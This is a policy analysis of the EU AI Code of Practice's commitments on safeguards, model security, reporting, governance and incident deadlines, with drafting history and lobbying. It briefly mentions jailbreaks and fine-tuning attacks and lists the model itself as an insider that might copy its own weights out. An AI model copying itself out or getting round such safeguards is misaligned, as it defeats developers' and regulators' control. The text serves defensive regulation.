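Under Commitments 5 to 10, a developer that has assessed a model's risks must keep them acceptable and be able to show the AI Office that it has. The commitments on safeguards and security concern the model itself. The other four mostly cover what the developer reports, which records it keeps and who inside the company is responsible for the risks.

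### Safeguards against misuse

Under Commitment 5, a signatory must give its model safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". This includes jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to get around the model's training to refuse, and fine-tuning attacks, in which someone retrains the model until it stops refusing. The safety chapter published by the European Commission gives examples of safeguards but makes none of them compulsory. Some are routine, such as filtering the model's inputs and outputs. Another is a technique that would give quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour, which probably no developer can achieve today.

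The burden of this duty depends on how the developer releases the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can watch for abuse and patch a filter quickly, but one that lets people download the parameters can't do either, and anyone with the file can try to train the model to stop refusing. A company releasing the parameters would therefore probably have to remove dangerous material from the training data or hold back the parameters at first. Meta and the Chinese developers of open-weight models haven't signed the code, so they would have to justify their own measures instead.

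The White House commitments contained no promise to build safeguards against misuse, apart from marking AI-generated content. In the Seoul commitments, however, companies agreed to describe safeguards that would keep severe risks below their thresholds, and not to release a model if they couldn't keep the risks that low. A refusal that users can easily get around doesn't keep a risk below its threshold, so the code's demand for robustness mostly spells out what the Seoul promise already implied. This makes Commitment 5 the best case for the defenders' view that the duties restate earlier promises.

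### Protecting the model from theft

Commitment 6 concerns theft, leaks and unauthorised access. The developer must first write a Security Goal that names at least two kinds of attacker its defences are meant to withstand.

The first is an outside group unconnected to any state. The code describes it as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The group already has major hacking infrastructure but no prior access to the company. Spread over six months, the full budget is about €16,700 per person per month, which makes the group comparable to a well-funded criminal gang.

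The second is insiders, including disgruntled employees, industrial spies on the payroll, senior managers and the model itself, which might copy its own parameters out of the company.

The Security Goal must also cover any other attackers the developer expects, given what its models can do now and will be able to do soon. A leading developer would struggle to deny that some foreign intelligence service wants its best model. But the code sets no minimum level of protection against states, so the developer decides how much is needed and defends that decision to the AI Office.

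An appendix then sets 25 security objectives and gives a way to reach each. Many are ordinary office security, such as multi-factor authentication, software updates and filters for phishing emails. Others are specific to AI developers:

- a register of every device and location that holds the parameters;
- encryption of stored parameters, with decryption only into temporary memory;
- a check at least every six months on which people and software can reach them;
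- background checks on staff who might get access;
- sandboxes that stop a model from reaching other systems;
- limits on how fast data can leave through any interface to the model.

The last of these works by slowing theft. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Copying it at a gigabyte a second takes 33 minutes. If no connection can send out more than a megabyte a second, copying it takes about 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice.

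Developers can replace a listed security measure with another that achieves the same objective if they justify the change in the model report. They can also phase in protection as the model becomes more capable. They need outside security reviews only if their own expertise is inadequate, and a confident developer will be slow to admit that it is.

Commitment 6 also exempts any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense, because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one. But as open-weight models improve, more closed models will qualify, and a developer slightly behind the best open model may not have to take any of these measures. The code doesn't explain how to compare two models when one is weaker overall but better at hacking. Article 55 of the Act requires adequate cybersecurity for every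 model with systemic risk and contains no such exemption, so a developer that relied on the exemption would be trusting the Commission's finding that the code is adequate.

For other models, the duty lasts until the developer publishes the parameters or securely deletes them, so a company that retires a model but keeps a copy must keep protecting it.

The companies had already promised much of this in outline. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that the Seoul signatories promised to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased model weights. They were echoing the White House text, which measured that protection against how each company guarded its own trade secrets. The code instead names an attacker to defend against and lists controls. It also counts the model as a possible insider, which the promise on weights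 didn't, although the White House signatories had agreed to test whether models could copy themselves.

Some leading companies had gone further on their own. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's May 2025 policy required audits of its security programme at the third of its safety levels, and OpenAI's April 2025 policy required independent security audits for models it rated "High". These audits depend on each company's own rating, whereas the code requires protection for a covered model from the start unless the exemption applies.

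### Model reports

The model report is the main document the AI Office receives about each model. It must give the developer's argument that the risks are acceptable and describe how the developer decided to proceed, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

Much of the rest is information that companies normally keep to themselves. The report must contain the model's system prompt and a list of topics on which the model should refuse instructions. The developer must describe how it uses the model to build or test other models, how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, and how its future models may differ. It must also disclose any much more efficient architecture or training method it has found that changes the risks. Some of these descriptions can be high-level, and EU law obliges the office to protect confidential information. But the developer can't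 black out passages unless a national security law requires it.

Suppose the developer from the earlier example releases its model on 31 July, with the model report. In October it wants to let the model operate a computer by itself. If that materially changes what the model can do, the developer must repeat the full risk assessment and finish the updated report before it launches the feature. The AI Office then gets the update within five business days, or later if the office first accepts an interim version.

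Events outside the developer's control can also force an update. One is a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one, including a rival's. Another is an improvement in testing methods that suggests the original assessment was wrong. The developer has "a reasonable amount of time" to make these updates.

If nothing happens, the developer must still update the report every six months for as long as the model is among its most capable on the market. It can skip the update in three cases:

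- the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed since the last report;
- the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer than a reference model for every risk the developer has identified.

Leading developers may rarely benefit from the first exception, because they keep adjusting their models after release. The second could help them more, because they often replace their best models. Developers can also cover several closely related models in one report and refer to information they have already given the office.

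The White House signatories had promised to publish a report on each significant new model, so this kind of reporting is familiar. They could leave out dangerous capabilities if they thought disclosure irresponsible, and they had no duty to update the report. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the Seoul signatories had agreed only to be "working toward" sharing information with others. The code is considerably stricter than both commitments because it requires a full report to a regulator and a schedule for updates.

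*GPAI Code of Practice*, a critique by ALLAI, the Dutch organisation whose president signed the letter of June 2025, takes a harsher view. It argues that frameworks and model reports "effectively formalise existing industry practices", naming the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Defenders of the code say nearly the same thing as praise, but ALLAI is complaining that companies had too much influence over the final text. The comparison fits frameworks better than model reports, since a company's general policy doesn't contain its system prompt or its plans for the next six months.

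ALLAI also wrongly objects that signatories needn't file a model-specific report before deployment. The code requires the report before release, as ALLAI correctly states in its own summary. But the worry behind the objection is reasonable, because a report that arrives on release day gives the AI Office no time to read it first.

The AI Office's ability to learn from these reports depends partly on how comparable they are. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, finds that developers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risks. Their methods, baselines and formats differ, so a regulator can't easily tell which of two models is more dangerous. The paper adds that evaluations have mostly covered ordinary public release, and have less consistently covered trusted-access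 programmes, in which vetted customers get a less restricted model. The developer in the example fixed its cyber problem by limiting dangerous functions to such customers, so its report could describe the public version thoroughly and still tell the office little about the version those customers use.

Martino Lena (2026) argues more broadly, in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, that developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Her criticism is somewhat overstated for signatories, who must explain the decision to proceed in the model report and keep a record of other key decisions for the office. It is stronger when applied to public disclosure, because outsiders may see none of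 this.

### Who answers for the risks

Commitment 8 is about the company's organisation. Under Measure 8.1, the developer must assign four responsibilities for managing systemic risk across its board, executives and operational teams, and to any internal and external auditors.

*Oversight* means supervising the whole system for managing risk. In the arrangement the code describes, this is the job of a board committee or an independent body such as a council.

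*Ownership* belongs to the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the heads of research and product. They manage the risks from their own models and lead the response if something goes wrong.

*Support and monitoring* goes to another executive, perhaps a chief risk officer, who helps carry out risk assessments and monitors the owners' work. This executive must not also run research or product development.

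*Assurance* is an independent check on whether all of this works. A head of internal audit, for example, examines the company's processes and reports to the board.

In the example, outside testers broke through the model's filters in late June. The head of product, as a risk owner, would be responsible for fixing them. The chief risk officer, who has no product deadline to meet, would assess whether the new filters were good enough, and the board committee would supervise both. An auditor might find in the autumn that the reassessment had skipped a step.

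A developer that follows this arrangement, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to satisfy Measure 8.1. The presumption covers only that measure, not compliance with the Act. The Future of Life Institute describes the arrangement as compulsory in its comparison of firms, but a developer can divide the four responsibilities differently if it can show that its structure is suitable.

Measure 8.1 is hard to apply partly because it allows different structures. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, released by the EU Publications Office on 28 October 2026, concentrates on this measure because it finds the greatest need for clarification there. The study interprets the measure by its ordinary wording, the surrounding law and its purpose. It also applies the EU law principles of proportionality and *effet utile*, which favours readings that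 give a rule practical effect.

These principles can conflict. Proportionality might let a small developer do without a large audit department. *Effet utile* would count against a risk committee that meets once a year and never sees a test result.

The study also relates all three measures under Commitment 8 to best practice in other safety-critical industries, and offers a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. This counts against the claim that the duties merely restate what AI companies had promised, because they are at least partly modelled on how other industries manage danger. The checklist came late, almost 15 months after the duties began to apply and nearly three months after the Commission gained the power to enforce them.

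Companies had made a general promise in Seoul, which Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* summarises as developing internal accountability and governance frameworks and "assigning sufficient resources to do so". Measure 8.2 nearly restates the promise about resources, but specifies that they include staff, money, information and computing power. Separating the people who create a risk from those who monitor it goes beyond the Seoul text.

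### How the firms compare on governance

The Future of Life Institute compared eight firms against these measures, using the safety frameworks that five of them had published by autumn 2025. The table shows its findings for each of the four responsibilities. "Ownership" here means who decides whether to release a model or how to respond to a dangerous result.

| Firm | Ownership | Support and monitoring | Assurance | Oversight |
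|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Responsible Scaling Officer | Audits of the security programme | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| OpenAI | Company leadership | Safety Advisory Group | Outside security audits for "High" models | Board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils approve response plans | AGI Safety Council | Audit mentioned only as an example | The same councils |
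| Meta | An unspecified leadership team | Unclear | None mentioned | Unclear |
| xAI | Not defined | Individual risk owners, but no monitoring body | None mentioned | None identified |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai | No framework found | No framework found | No framework found | No framework found |

OpenAI came closest on oversight, because its board committee could reverse management's decisions. Anthropic also involved its board, but the officer who monitored its policy shared the release decision with the chief executive, which may fit poorly with the code's idea of an independent monitor. xAI didn't explain in its framework how it decided whether to deploy models, and argued there that the expected benefits of releasing a model "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark".

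Assurance was the weakest of the four. Even at Anthropic and OpenAI, the audits the Future of Life Institute describes were about security, whereas the code calls for assurance over the whole process of assessing and reducing risk. Stelling and colleagues graded frameworks on similarly broad criteria: an independent assurance body (typically an internal audit function), a risk officer and a board committee on risk.

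These documents can make a company look less organised than it is. Alphabet and Meta are listed companies with internal auditors, and they could extend those auditors' work to AI risk without creating a new department. The comparison is also partly out of date, because it uses a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced and takes some of the entries for Google DeepMind from an older framework.

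### Staff who raise concerns

Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture". The indicators include leaders who explain the framework to staff, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. A company with such a culture also reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year and doesn't dismiss, demote or sue people for giving the authorities information they reasonably believe to be true about systemic risks.

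These are all examples, including the one about retaliation. The binding part of the measure is more general, so an employee who loses her job after writing to the AI Office would do better to rely on the EU's whistleblower directive, which the code does not change. It is unclear how far that directive would help an engineer in San Francisco.

The White House and Seoul commitments did not cover whistleblowers, but some companies had already adopted measures of their own. By 2025 Anthropic let staff anonymously report breaches of its policy to the responsible officer and the board, and it prohibited non-disparagement clauses that could stop people from speaking about safety. OpenAI tracked and investigated reports under a policy on raising concerns. xAI's policy let employees report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. The institute found nothing on internal reporting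 or retaliation in the frameworks of Google DeepMind and Meta, though large companies may well keep such rules in separate documents.

### Relief for smaller firms

Most of the code's relief for smaller firms concerns organisation and paperwork. Small and medium-sized enterprises qualify, as do small mid-caps, which have outgrown that category but are still fairly small. These firms can assign oversight to one board member instead of a committee. They don't need an internal audit function if the board periodically reviews the risk process, for example by approving the yearly check of the framework. They can also put less detail into model reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation.

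The security measures and the incident deadlines contain no special provision for startups. A recital mentions possible exemptions from some reporting commitments, but a startup with a covered model would probably need the same encryption as Google and have to report a death just as quickly.

### Reporting serious incidents

Commitment 9 has the firmest numbers in the chapter. It requires a developer to send an initial report to the AI Office, and to national authorities where applicable, by a deadline that depends on the harm.

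| Harm to which the model contributed | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental-rights rules | 15 days |

The period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. A suspicion with "reasonable likelihood" is enough, and the involvement can be indirect. The deadlines are in days, while many others in the chapter are in business days, so weekends apparently count. The developer can miss them only in exceptional circumstances.

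A criminal gang might use the example developer's model to shut down several hospitals. If an investigator sends the developer logs linking the attack to its model on Friday, and the disruption is serious and irreversible, the report is due on Sunday. The developer might argue that the disruption is reversible because the hospitals will be running again in a week, but it would still have to report a serious cyberattack by Wednesday.

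The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events as far as the developer knows it, and the developer's response. The developer updates the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. Within 60 days of resolving it, the developer must file a final report that analyzes the root cause, including the inputs and outputs involved and any safeguards that failed. One report can cover several similar incidents that happen close together. The developer keeps its records for at least five years after the incident or the date of the document, whichever is later.

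Measure 9.1 is meant to prevent companies from avoiding reports by not looking for incidents. The developer has to check sources such as police and press reports, social media and incident databases, and tell users and companies that build on its model how to report problems. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Near misses don't need separate reports, but the final report must include any related pattern of them that the developer has detected.

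The incident category with the longest reporting deadline could produce the most work. For example, an employer in Spain might find that a hiring tool built on the model illegally discriminates against women. That could be a serious incident if the model was at least indirectly responsible, and developers with hundreds of millions of users might face many such cases. The amount of work will depend heavily on the phrase "reasonable likelihood" and on the rule that a report's detail should match the severity of the incident.

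The earlier promises included nothing like this. The White House signatories agreed to work toward sharing information about risks and to reward people who found weaknesses, but they accepted no duty to tell a government that their model had hurt someone. The notification policies that the Future of Life Institute found in 2025 mostly concerned test results. Anthropic would tell the US government if a model needed stronger protections than those of the company's second safety level, and Google DeepMind would share information with governments when a model reached one of its critical capability levels. Z.ai, which had no published framework, told the institute that it had a written policy of promptly notifying a regulator if a model exceeded its "unacceptable-risk" threshold. These policies give governments useful warning, but a company could follow all of them without reporting a death caused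 by its model.

### Records and public summaries

Commitment 10 requires a developer to keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards and, as far as the developer knows, how the model fits into AI systems. The developer must keep these for at least ten years after the model goes on the market and provide them if the AI Office asks. It must also keep track of its key decisions on risk and its reasons for choosing any particular method it relies on to comply. It doesn't have to collect that information in one place until the office requests it.

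A company that released a model in August 2025 would have to be able to explain its tests ten years later, in August 2035, probably long after the people who ran them had left. Storing the records costs little, but it is harder to record decisions well enough for a stranger to follow them, and neither the White House nor the Seoul promises included that requirement.

The duty to inform the public is much lighter. A developer must publish a summary of its framework or a model report only if doing so would help to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary of a model report must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms, but the developer can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its security. It doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer.

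The code is looser on public reporting than the White House commitments, which called for public reports on all significant new models within their scope. It is also looser than the Seoul commitments on frameworks. ALLAI welcomed the publication requirement but questioned how much meaningful transparency redacted documents and high-level summaries would provide. A company that fully complied with the code could disclose less to the public than it had previously promised, even while giving a regulator far more information than it had ever promised.

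### All ten commitments compared with the promises

The table compares the ten commitments with the promises of a company that joined both the White House and Seoul commitments. "Restated" means a company that kept its promises would have little more to do. "Tightened" means it had promised the same kind of activity to a looser standard, and "new" means it had promised nothing equivalent. All ten would be new for Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi, which made neither set of promises.

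| Commitment | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety framework | Tightened | Seoul required a framework, but no forecasts, yearly search for lapses or unredacted copy for a regulator. |
| 2. Identifying risks | Tightened | Companies can no longer leave out any of four risks, including large-scale manipulation. |
| 3. Analysing risks | Tightened | Companies had promised to test, but to no minimum standard and without independent evaluators. |
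| 4. Deciding whether risks are acceptable | Tightened | The Seoul pledge to halt had no safety margin or written justification to a regulator. |
| 5. Safeguards | Restated | Seoul already called for safeguards that keep risks below a threshold, and developers still choose them. |
| 6. Security | Tightened | A named attacker and listed controls replace each company's own standard for its secrets. |
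| 7. Model reports | Tightened | Public reports with wide discretion become detailed reports to the AI Office, with regular updates. |
| 8. Responsibility | Tightened | Seoul covered roles and resources, but not independent monitoring of the people who create the risk. |
| 9. Serious incidents | New | No earlier promise required a company to report actual harm, let alone within 2 to 15 days. |
| 10. Records and publication | New | No earlier promise required ten years of records, although the duty to publish is looser than before. |

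## How the duties changed during drafting

The drafters published three drafts before the final code, and the number of commitments for providers of models with systemic risk fell from 19 to ten during drafting. If the drafters did this by removing whatever companies weren't already doing, the duties are close to existing practice partly because companies bargained for lighter ones.

### From 19 commitments to ten

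The European Commission published the first draft on 14 November 2024 (*Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). It had 17 measures for the upper tier, but many were unfinished. The drafters left open questions among the measures, including what counted as a serious incident and who would be an appropriate outside evaluator.

The second draft followed on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) had 19 commitments for the upper tier, which took up about 40 pages, roughly twice as many pages as in November. It also included key performance indicators to track whether a company was meeting its commitments. The drafters called the indicators preliminary and warned that nothing in the draft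 was certain to survive.

By March 2025, the drafters had cut the list to 16 commitments and removed the KPIs. They explained in the draft published by the European Commission that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. The final text in July had ten commitments. The table shows what happened to the March commitments that are no longer separate.

| March 2025 commitment | Place in the final text | Change |
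|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment throughout a model's life | Commitments 1 and 3 | Mostly reorganised |
| Adequacy assessments | Commitment 1 | Now a check of the company's framework |
| Independent external assessors | Commitment 3 and Appendix 3.5 | Still a duty, with two exemptions |
| No retaliation against staff | Measure 8.3 | A firm promise became an example of good practice |
| Notifications to the AI Office | Commitments 1 and 7 | Divided between the framework and the model report |
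| Documentation; public transparency | Commitment 10 | Two commitments became one |

The drafters therefore cut less than the drop from 16 to ten suggests. Of the commitments in the table, they weakened the one on retaliation the most. Under the March draft, signatories would have promised outright not to retaliate against any worker who told the AI Office about systemic risks, and to tell staff every year about any AI Office mailbox for such reports.

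Other duties became stricter. The November draft had no fixed deadlines for reporting incidents, while the final text allows two to 15 days. The November draft also let a company describe in its framework how a cost-benefit analysis might allow it to continue after its own conditions for stopping had been met. Under Commitment 4 of the final text, a company may not proceed unless it finds the risks acceptable.

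The testing standard also became stricter, at least in its wording. The November draft called for "best-in-class" evaluations, which suggests matching the leading companies. The final text calls for state-of-the-art evaluations, which is a more demanding standard.

The March draft required security at or above the third level on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation. The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), dropped the scale but kept the same two kinds of attacker, non-state groups and insiders. The March draft also referred to RAND's two highest levels for protecting a model from foreign governments. The final text names no levels, which gives companies some freedom over how to provide that protection.

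### What Microsoft and Google asked for

Organisations that lobby the German parliament or government have to file their main position papers in a public register. The register shows who wrote the papers on the code, which don't name their authors. Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025) shows that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the economics ministry a two-page paper about the December draft on 10 February 2025 and a five-page paper about the March draft on 8 April.

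Google's German subsidiary sent the economics ministry a 102-page document on 15 January, the day comments on the December draft were due. On 17 February it sent the finance ministry a two-page summary of its objections, according to Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025). *AI Act Code of Practice* (2025), a one-page note to members of parliament, warned that the code could upset the balance between innovation and compliance that the Act had preserved.

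The next table compares the main requests with the final text. It draws on Microsoft's *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* and *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, and on Google's *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, all from 2025.

| Request | Company | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Stop KPIs from prescribing methods | Google | No KPIs |
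| Merge overlapping commitments | Microsoft | Ten commitments instead of 16 |
| End six-monthly reports on whether the framework is adequate and followed | Microsoft | A yearly check, though model reports still normally need six-monthly updates |
| Remove an early assessment of each model | Microsoft | No separate assessment |
| Remove reporting of near misses | Microsoft | No separate reports, but patterns go into the final incident report |
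| Reduce public transparency | Google | Summaries only, where they help to assess or reduce risk |
| Make outside testing optional | Both | Compulsory, with two exemptions |
| Make manipulation an optional risk | Microsoft | Still compulsory |

The companies won more concessions on paperwork than on what they had to test. On KPIs, the drafters conceded more than Google's summary had asked for. One December provision would have required companies to commit a specific percentage of their engineering hours, which Microsoft said would lock in current methods and discourage automation. The objection is reasonable because a company that automated half its testing might miss its target even if it tested more.

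The match between requests and outcomes doesn't prove that these two companies caused the changes. The drafters received 354 survey responses on the November draft and 336 on the December one, and others wanted less paperwork too. Twelve associations from Europe's digital sector thought the March draft's reporting duties were too cumbersome and called the draft "an encouraging - but still insufficient - step in the right direction", as Agence Europe reported in *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

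Statements from two industry bodies in July suggest that the code became lighter during drafting. BSA (2025), a software industry association, welcomed changes that made the final version more flexible and "therefore workable". The German digital association Bitkom (2025) found the final version simpler than the first drafts and closer to the text of the Act, but still too bureaucratic, with broad and vaguely worded testing duties.

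### External evaluation

The draft the European Commission published in November would have committed signatories to "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", possibly by the AI Office itself. The Decoder pointed out in *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* that the Act did not provide for such external audits.

Under terms added in the December draft, outside evaluators would have received, on request, enough time, engineering support and computing power, as well as "non-restrictive" access to the model. Microsoft wrote that these terms "go far beyond the still-evolving norms", under which companies gave selected assessors access subject to strict guidelines and confidentiality. Google warned that compulsory outside assessments could expose its intellectual property and create bottlenecks.

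The drafters kept the duty to get outside assessment in March but exempted models that could "be deemed sufficiently safe". The duty was still "fiercely contested" on 20 March, according to the think tank interface's *Position Statement* (2025). Interface argued that stringent outside assessment was vital to the integrity of companies' safety processes.

In April, Microsoft argued that the code should not require external testing, because the code is meant to help companies comply with the Act, and Recital 114 of the Act allows testing to be internal or external, as appropriate. The argument has some force, because a company that refused to sign the code would still have to justify its own testing to the AI Office. But Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, and drafters could reasonably conclude that a company checking its own work doesn't meet that standard.

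Microsoft proposed encouraging outside assessment before release rather than requiring it, and only if the model posed more risk than existing ones, the company lacked enough expertise of its own, and it could find qualified assessors. The final exemptions resemble two of these conditions: they cover similarly safe models and companies that search for qualified assessors but find none. In-house expertise does not exempt a company, though that condition would have helped Microsoft and Google most.

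### The Frontier Model Forum's statement

Caroli and Uuk supported their claim about existing practice by citing the Frontier Model Forum, which had reportedly accepted in February 2025 that the code largely matched the industry's best practices. The March draft did not yet exist, so the forum was presumably referring to the December draft.

Microsoft and Google founded the forum with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2023. In the same month as the forum's reported statement, Microsoft and Google told German ministries that the December draft went too far.

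The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because "largely" allows exceptions and Microsoft's phrase about evolving norms concerned only the terms of access for evaluators. But the companies' other objections covered security, public transparency, six-monthly reports and much of the documentation, so "largely" would have to allow a lot of exceptions.

An industry body may stress how much its members already do in order to look responsible, and a company may call a duty unprecedented because it wants the duty removed. The lobbying papers are probably the better guide to which duties would be burdensome, because they are specific and the companies chose which duties to oppose.

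If the forum was right about the December draft, the defenders' case is somewhat stronger. That draft had nearly twice as many commitments as the final text, along with key performance indicators and looser limits on evaluators' access. A company whose practice largely matched the draft should have found most of the final text easier to meet, except for the incident deadlines.

### When the AI Office sees a model report

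The AI Office's opportunity to examine models before release shrank considerably during drafting. The November draft would have required signatories to send the office the same reports they used for their own decisions, and to do so "ahead of the decisions they pertain to", in particular before putting a new model on the market.

The March draft would have required companies to submit their model reports on release and a separate assessment four weeks after notifying the AI Office of the model. Microsoft said the assessment would have covered forecasts of the model's capabilities, possible risks and plans for dealing with them. It objected that the assessment would be premature and misleading because training would usually still be under way.

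The developer in the earlier example notified the Commission on 19 January, so its assessment would have been due on 16 February, three and a half months before training ended on 31 May. Microsoft was therefore right that the office would have learned little about the finished model. But the office would have learned what the developer expected and how it planned to respond before anyone could test that model.

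Microsoft suggested moving the useful parts into the framework and the model report, and the drafters did roughly that. They put the forecasts in the framework, and firms can now submit the full model report after release.

This change matters more to companies than most of the cuts to paperwork because it affects launch dates. A company that must submit a full report before release can't launch until the report is finished, and it may then face questions while competitors are launching. The office couldn't have blocked a release under any of the drafts, but if it had received the full report beforehand, it could have asked about a weak safeguard before millions of people were using the model.

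### Risks to fundamental rights

In November, the drafters listed six risks that every signatory would treat as systemic. Four became the compulsory risks in the final text. The fifth, the use of models to automate AI research, is now part of the loss-of-control risk. The sixth, large-scale illegal discrimination, is no longer on the compulsory list.

By March, assessing discrimination and many other risks to fundamental rights was optional. Politicians who had negotiated the Act wrote a letter of protest that month, arguing that the drafters were narrowing a law Parliament and the member states had already agreed on.

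Microsoft wanted to narrow the list further by making manipulation optional too. It argued that manipulation is hard to measure in a model alone because it depends heavily on how a company builds the model into a product, and that the Act already bans manipulative AI systems. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued instead for regulating models in her response to the March draft. She said regulators set safety standards for car engines rather than certifying each type of vehicle built with the same engine.

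Her analogy works better for some risks than others. A model's ability to help design a weapon carries over into every product built on it, but whether a hiring tool discriminates also depends on the employer's data and instructions, much as a car's safety depends on its brakes as well as its engine.

The drafters left manipulation on the compulsory list. They partly addressed the negotiators' complaint by requiring companies to at least consider discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights. A company can still exclude discrimination on the ground that much weaker models discriminate too. Against this, the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly mentions harm to fundamental rights, so an interpretation that usually excludes such harm is suspiciously narrow.

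A company that excludes discrimination from the risks it assesses does not have to write scenarios for it, test for it or set a limit on acceptable risk. Companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 agreed to test for bias, so one of them could follow the code and still do less about discrimination than it had promised.

### Complaints about privileged access

Critics blamed such changes on the companies' influence over the process. In *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, warned that major American technology companies had influenced the March draft and that it might merely legitimise existing practices. ALLAI made a similar complaint about the final text.

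Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, concluded that "Big Tech enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process", Agence Europe reported in *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*. They also raised concerns about conflicts of interest and said the Commission had failed to respond. By early June they were taking the complaint to the European Ombudswoman, who investigates EU institutions, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). Paul Nemitz, a former senior Commission official, and Amin Oueslati of the think tank The Future Society objected specifically to American companies' privileged access.

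The official record partly supports the complaint. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* offered model providers and member states dedicated workshops for the last round, but said only that the chairs "plan to invite" civil society groups and downstream companies to additional ones. All participants in the wider process could join the working-group discussions. The Act also gives providers a central role in drawing up codes, and the drafters needed to know which tests were technically possible. But providers could use the same meetings to argue for lighter duties.

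The Commission answered that independent experts wrote the code, and said so in the titles of its announcements of the second and third drafts. The drafters made the same point in their final statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. In the December and March drafts, they added that the AI Office had chosen them partly because they had no financial interests in the matter. This addresses a suspicion that the chairs were working for the companies, but not the complaint that companies had more opportunities to persuade them.

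Google called the December version of the public transparency duty excessive and a security risk. By March, the duty was already narrow, requiring companies to publish information only "where necessary" for assessing and reducing systemic risks. In July, members of the European Parliament protested at late cuts to it. The "where necessary" condition makes some sense, since the Act's safety duties concern reducing risk and do not create a general right to information. But outsiders who haven't seen a company's report are often best placed to judge whether publication would reduce a risk, and under the final text the company makes that judgement first.

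## What compliance costs, and how companies responded

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what the final code costs a provider. Existing figures cover an earlier version of the Act, a draft of the code, or the Act as a whole. Companies and their critics have mostly argued about the burden without estimating its cost.

### The published estimates

The most detailed figures are in *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis*, which the think tank The Future Society released in December 2023, as the last round of negotiations on the Act approached. The think tank estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b, the European Parliament's proposal for these models, because it considered that version the strictest under negotiation. It assumed that each model would require five extra staff on San Francisco salaries for three months, or longer for larger models. It also assumed that outside evaluators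 would charge $3,000 a day and that some models would fail and need a second evaluation. It added a flat sum for documentation and quality management, based on the Commission's 2021 study of high-risk systems.

| Training compute (operations) | Internal tests | Outside tests | Documentation and quality management | Total | Share of investment in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
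| 10^25 | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society called these costs negligible and used them to argue for stricter rules. It assumed San Francisco salaries, which it puts at two to three times the European level, and this raises its estimates. But its percentages are small partly because it compared compliance costs with everything a developer must invest, including buying the chips outright, which comes to €234 million for a model at the compute threshold. The Commission puts the cost of training such a model at tens of millions of euros. Compliance costs of €1 million would be 2% of a €50 million training run, which is still modest.

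More importantly, the think tank's estimate included nothing for security upgrades or delayed releases, and Article 28b didn't set deadlines for reporting incidents or require six-monthly updates. The think tank called its estimate an "upper bound" for the Act's requirements, but the estimate can't be an upper bound for a code that nobody had written yet.

Brundage made a rougher estimate a few weeks after the code's second draft came out. He thought a large company would need at most one extra programme manager, one lawyer and one engineer, and was sure it wouldn't need several dozen people. At The Future Society's salary figures, those three would cost about €825,000 a year. He made one exception, for the indicator on engineering hours that Microsoft also opposed. It would have set the time spent drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities at 75% of that spent on the company's largest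 non-safety project. Brundage thought companies would have to nearly double their engineering staff or cut other work dramatically to meet it. The drafters dropped the indicator, so only his estimate of at most three extra staff still applies.

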